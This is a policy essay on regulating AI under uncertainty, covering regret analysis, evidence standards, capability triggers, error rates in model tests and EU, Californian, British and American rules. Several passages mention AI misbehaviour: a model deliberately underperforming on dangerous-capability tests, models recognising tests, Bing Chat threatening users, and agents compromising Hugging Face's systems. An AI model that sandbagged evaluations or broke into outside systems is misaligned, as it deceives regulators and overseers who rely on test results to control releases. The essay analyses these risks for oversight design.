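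A government can learn while it postpones a decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, distinguishes a company that waits from one that runs a small pilot. Both can still choose later, but only the second gains experience. Mandatory disclosure could give a government similar experience, as long as it employs people who can understand the reports. If nobody reads them, the government has spent money on disclosure and learned no more than it would have by waiting.

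### Rules can be irreversible too

A rule, like the release of model weights, can be hard to reverse. Companies that have paid for licences may lobby to keep out competitors, and legislators may not find time to repeal a law whose costs few voters notice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming that results if they wait.

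Whether a government should adopt a rule may depend on how easily it can repeal it. Suppose the payoffs in the example build up evenly over four years, and a government that repeals licensing gets the payoffs of waiting from then on. If the government can tell within a year that progress isn't accelerating and repeals the rule at once, the largest regret of licensing falls from 18 to 4.5. That is slightly below the trigger policy's 5, so licensing would be the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret. If repeal takes two years, the largest regret of licensing is 9, and the trigger policy again has the lower regret. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, could make quick repeal more likely. But the clause would be dangerous if progress accelerated and the legislature was too divided to renew the law.

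*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses a simple climate model to show when each kind of irreversibility should determine the policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but governments should act early if scientists learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. Studies with realistic climate figures usually favour early action.

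That result doesn't transfer directly to AI. Researchers can measure some new capabilities within weeks, which favours waiting, but they may learn very little about rare catastrophes before one happens. The case for early action is therefore stronger where a release is permanent and the harm is hard to study in advance, as with open weights that might help people make biological weapons. Waiting for evidence is safer before regulating AI in recruitment, because employers can stop using a bad system and courts can award compensation to the applicants it harmed.

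### Applying these methods to AI policy

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly recommends such methods for AI, and calculations that compare actual AI laws across many futures are hard to find. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers be able to act early and scale up their response, that rules change quickly with conditions, and that risk thresholds suit systems with complex behaviour. The first two proposals fit the trigger policy well, but they don't show when it would work better than licensing. A government could find out by using methods from other fields. For instance, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a British case study that used robust decision making to evaluate state support for nuclear power.

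Several researchers now emphasise resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide by Mila-supported researchers. The guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, stop harms from spreading and keep the capacity to adapt, instead of relying only on predicted probabilities. Brian Jackson of RAND (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026) argues that resilience should also be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

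Suppose the example also included resilience measures, in the form of better hospital cybersecurity and emergency planning. Suppose they add one point of loss in every future, but reduce the loss from unrestrained acceleration from 60 points to 40 before that point is added. With these measures, the trigger policy would have a lower largest regret than licensing as long as the trigger failed less than 40% of the time, compared with 26% without them. The combination would also have a lower largest regret than the trigger policy alone whenever the failure rate was above 5%.

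Expected value is a stricter test. The measures save 20 points only if progress accelerates and the trigger also fails, so they are worth their one-point cost only if the chance of both is above 5%. If the chance of acceleration is 20%, the trigger would have to fail in more than a quarter of those cases. A government can invest in resilience without knowing these probabilities, but it needs a rough estimate of them to decide how much to spend. It doesn't need one for measures that pay for themselves anyway, such as hospital security that also stops ordinary criminals.

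## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

Few AI rules pay for themselves the way better hospital security can, and the companies that would have to follow them often object that nobody has shown that the harm is real. Researchers and officials disagree more about how much proof a government should have before it overrules that objection than about what the evidence shows. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Stephen Casper of MIT have taken opposite sides, though both helped write Bengio's first two reports.

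### The case for a high bar

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects objections to AI regulation that cite a lack of evidence, in order to argue against them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, described action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". In Britain, a House of Lords committee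 made a similar complaint in 2024, calling the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

Newsom rejected only one bill, and he wrote in the same message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Casado's demand goes further. The right thing to measure is marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. But the trial by Hong and colleagues measured it for novices in biology, and the result was still compatible with AI halving or doubling their chance of success. A government that waits until it understands the marginal risk of biological attacks may wait through several generations of models.

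Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They would require strong evidence of risk only for "highly committal" policy, which presumably means measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. Supporters of this approach also want governments to speed up evidence gathering by encouraging testing before release, making companies tell the public more, tracking harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

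Ministries also mean different things by "evidence". Health officials usually mean trials or patient data, while finance officials routinely act on forecasts from economic models. If a government applied the health ministry's standard to loss of control over AI, it could never act before control was lost.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI is biased, so a regulator who relies on it will neglect some harms. Companies choose what to reveal. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can check fairly easily whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtle bias in how it describes people is much harder to detect. And a good safety record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger,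 which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down.

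They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaigns, placing Lofgren's letter beside testimony from 1965 and asking readers to guess which is which. The wording is strikingly similar, but people with good reasons to wait would use it too. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". What gets delayed depends on who has to supply the proof. When a medicines regulator demands it, the drug company has to wait to sell its drug. AI products are usually on sale already, so the same demand delays regulation.

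Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name any. This was poor practice, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The two sides are closer on the main question than they sound. Both want more disclosure soon, and both would require more evidence for a ban than for a requirement to file a form. They mostly disagree about which rules impose little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", and they are probably right for a company that spends $500 million on a training run. This is less true of other items on their list. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so the documents could create legal risk for the company.

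Companies also fear that the information they hand over will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That is a good reply if lawmakers interpret the information correctly, but they might not, because recorded incidents will rise after any reporting law, even if AI has become no more dangerous.

### Resilience as the alternative

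In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan (who also signed the 2024 article) and Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures adopted out of fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could do serious harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. For instance, a strict licensing system might leave a few large companies in control of AI.

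Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the proposed policies in four groups: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the technical and policy capacity that defences need, those that help however AI develops, and those that assume people stay in control. Only the last group depends on the forecast behind them being right, so a government can accept most of the programme without accepting the forecast.

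They forecast that AI will take decades to transform society, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Adoption figures give this some support. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose rapidly from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, but that still left about four in five firms without it. Criminals, however, can adopt new tools without going through a procurement department. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides, states that "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks. That looks optimistic given the increase in reported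 attacks, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that slow early effects do not show that later effects will be slow. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, for other reasons. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, adds that the argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Resilience is also limited as a policy because hospitals can become harder to attack without anyone learning more about the models. A government that did nothing else would face the same evidence dilemma the following year.

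### Matching the measure to the evidence

A government can put a rough number on "enough evidence". Suppose a measure wastes an amount C if the danger does not exist, and brings a net gain of B if it does. On average, the measure is worth adopting when the probability of the danger exceeds:

C / (C + B)

One standard of proof for all AI policy makes little sense, because policies differ in how much they could waste or gain. In a hypothetical case, a disclosure rule that would either waste £10 million or gain £1 billion is worthwhile if the chance of the gain is above about 1%. A licensing system that would either waste £2 billion or gain £8 billion is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%.

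| Measure | Evidence needed first | Evidence it produces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests and safety plans | A plausible danger | What developers checked and found | Staff time and some trade secrets | Companies publish vague or flattering documents |
| Incident reporting | One incident, or a credible way for one to happen | Types of failure, including near misses | Staff to write and read the reports | The definition is too narrow, or companies hide what might get them fined |
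| Outside testing | Signs that developers' own tests are inconclusive | Results that the developer did not select | Skilled testers, some delay and a security risk | Testers get too little time or access, or the model behaves differently in tests |
| Whistleblower protection | Almost none | Problems that managers would rather hide | Investigating mistaken complaints | Staff don't trust the protection, or nobody follows up |
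| Licensing | Good evidence that some models could do severe harm and that tests can identify them | Test results for every model covered | Delayed products and less competition | Dangerous models pass, or developers move abroad |
| A halt to development | Strong evidence for a long, general halt, and much less for suspending one model for two weeks | Research done during the pause, but no data from use | Lost benefits | Other countries continue, or nobody learns anything |

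Governments often try voluntary disclosure first because it needs no new law. The American experience in 2026 is not encouraging. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the most advanced models, but had not released it. Later that month, President Trump announced an accord with AI company leaders that includes internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Such reviews may well improve safety inside the companies, but they do little for an outside assessor unless somebody publishes the results.

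Companies also have legal reasons to disclose as little as possible. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice that warns engineers about putting safety worries in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is sensible advice for a client, but if everyone follows it, the most careful companies will promise less. A legal duty to keep written records removes the disadvantage of being the only company that keeps them.

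Similarly, if a company pays a fine for every incident it reports, its staff will find reasons not to count things as incidents. To avoid this problem, American aviation regulators give pilots some protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. An AI regulator could do the same and punish concealment heavily.

Whistleblower protection is the cheapest item in the table and may be the most neglected. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing in October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee was right to put their evidence to company representatives immediately afterwards, because a former employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But MPs could only ask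 questions, whereas a regulator with access to internal records could have checked the answers.

Licensing needs evidence that some future model could cause a disaster and that examiners could tell that model from a safe one. Its supporters tend to concentrate on the first point, but even if everyone agreed on it, licensing would delay safe and dangerous models alike unless examiners could tell them apart. Research on better tests is therefore also preparation for licensing, and a government can fund it long before deciding whether licences are a good idea.

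### Designing a trigger

A trigger lets a government agree on a strict rule now but apply it only if a particular result appears. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it ever will, can still agree on how to respond to that result. Someone who is certain that AI will never become dangerous gives up little by accepting the rule, because they expect it never to apply.

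The table sets out an invented trigger for open-weight models, where a mistaken release is permanent.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | How often the model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network without human help | Real hospitals are much easier to attack than the copy |
| Threshold | Five successes in 20 attempts | Politicians reopen the argument once they see the result |
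| Who measures | A government institute with a legal right to test before release | The institute depends on the developer for access |
| What follows | The developer may not publish the weights until a regulator completes a review, within 60 days | The regulator has nobody qualified to do the review |
| Who can override | A minister, in either direction, for up to 90 days and with published reasons | Overrides become routine |

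The override should work in both directions, because a faulty test can make a harmless model look dangerous, and a model can be dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover. To discourage abuse, the institute should publish its result whatever the minister decides.

Several AI companies already have something like triggers in their safety policies, which call for stricter safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The company chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets unclear results and can rewrite the policy. These policies are useful drafts for a law, but a trigger gives the public little protection if the company it regulates can change it.

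Some observables, such as training compute, are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Casper and colleagues defend using compute for process rules, because a threshold in the wrong place only makes a few extra companies register. They think a rule against releasing certain models would need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, although compute may be the only practical measure until governments can evaluate models well. An observable has to track the harm more closely when crossing the threshold triggers heavier restrictions.

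### How early the trigger has to go off

AI keeps improving while officials prepare a response. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, capability doubles five times during an 18-month response, growing 32-fold. At the older doubling time of seven months, it grows about sixfold. To have a rule in force on time, a government has to divide the capability level it worries about by this growth factor and set the trigger at the result. The table assumes that the government wants the rule to apply when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month (170 hours).

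| Time needed to respond | Growth at 3.6 months | Trigger level | Growth at 7 months | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.3 hours | 5.9-fold | 29 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 54 hours | 1.8-fold | 94 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 95 hours | 1.3-fold | 126 hours |

The best public models passed 5.3 hours around the start of 2026 and reached up to 27 hours by November. A government that needs 18 months to respond would therefore be almost a year late at the faster doubling rate and have hardly any time to spare at the slower one. If it needed only three months, it would have about six months to spare even at the faster rate. Responding faster would help more here than settling which doubling time is right.

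Most of the 18 months would go on work that a government can do beforehand. Legislators can pass the rule now and leave it dormant until the trigger is met. Officials can write the guidance, hire the reviewers and rehearse the decision with an invented test result. Governments also have to allow for delays in measurement. For example, a trigger that relies on tests of public models will go off late because companies' internal models are more advanced.

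A time horizon measures capability, so reaching 170 hours would not itself be a disaster. A real trigger should use a measure closer to the harm, and officials would need to know how fast that measure grows. If they don't know, they can repeat the calculation with several growth rates and check whether any leaves too little time.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The hospital test will sometimes give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose regulators would tolerate a model with a true success rate of 10% but would consider a rate of 40% dangerous. The table shows how often they would reach the wrong conclusion after 20 attempts.

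| Successes that set off the trigger | False alarms (true rate 10%) | Missed alarms (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 0.4% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 5% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 42% |

The right threshold depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. For a model with open weights, a regulator might accept many false alarms and choose a threshold of three. Five or even eight may be better for a model that the company can withdraw.

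Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. If the institute tests 100 models a year and two are dangerous, a threshold of five will give about four false alarms and two genuine ones. The first response to an alarm should therefore be a small step, such as a second round of 20 attempts. If the strict rule applies only when a model reaches the threshold in both rounds, nine out of ten alarms will be genuine, but the share of dangerous models missed will rise from 5% to 10%. More attempts in each round would reduce both kinds of error.

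Running more attempts doesn't help if the model deliberately performs below its ability during tests. A model that could succeed 40% of the time but succeeds only 10% of the time during tests would fall short of the five-success threshold 96% of the time, and retesting it would give the same misleading result. Since some models can recognise tests, a government shouldn't rely on test results alone. It could add a second trigger based on incidents, such as an agent breaking into an outside system during ordinary work.

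The two mistakes also differ politically. A false alarm annoys a company that can immediately complain about the cost, while a missed alarm may go unnoticed for years. After two or three false alarms, ministers will be tempted to raise the threshold, regardless of the calculations. Publishing the expected number of false alarms before the system starts would make that temptation easier to resist.

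### What governments have required so far

The European Union demands the most evidence from developers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

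The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk before harm occurs, but only if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Independent scientists on an advisory panel can also send it a formal alert about a model. These rules partly set out when the Commission can act, but no figure defines when a concern becomes substantiated, so a developer can dispute every case. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU already had nine of their 15 measures in full, while Britain and the United States had one each.

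California changed course within a year. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm already observed. It recommended more public information from developers, outside assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had signed the 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues. Her role in both supports the view that the two camps agree on a lot in practice.

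Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally. That covers some of what the EU's rules leave out. California requires almost no evidence of harm before imposing these duties, which is reasonable because it cannot use the law to stop a release. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the cost of a leading training run.

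The incident definition is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute at length whether the agents did that. A definition that covered any unauthorised access to an outside system would be easier to apply and catch more near misses.

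In June 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a national law that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Six months between audits is a long time at the recent pace of progress. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the plan did too little. The freeze is itself a major commitment, so anyone who wants strong evidence before a state regulates AI should also want it before Congress stops every state from doing so for three years. States have shown little sign of waiting, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported later that month.

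*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* appeared on the OECD's website in December 2026, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé ask governments to do work more than they ask developers to provide evidence. They argue that policymakers must still make decisions when probabilities are uncertain, because people and firms are already using the systems, and that they can learn from how other fields have handled uncertainty. Their emphasis on resilience suits a small country with no leading developer to regulate, but a country where developers test and release their models can also demand evidence from them.

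Britain has excellent AI testers but few powers over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found ten gaps in the country's system. Five concern evidence that developers would have to supply or let others obtain: access to models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Others concern stronger powers, including the power to stop a deployment. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on cooperation that companies could withdraw.

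The government had been slower to commit itself. On 4 September, the chair of another committee asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Later that month, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit him to act on any test result.

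By 30 November the prime minister was more specific. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but warned that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks with rapid incident reports, independent verification, and AI for good. The letter was enough to support openness and verification, which a government can justify on uncertain evidence, but it would not have been enough to support a long halt.

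None of the four principles includes a threshold. The first gap the committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and it thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide what that definition is. Until ministers do, the institute can report what a model does in a test, but neither the institute nor the developer can know which result would stop a release.
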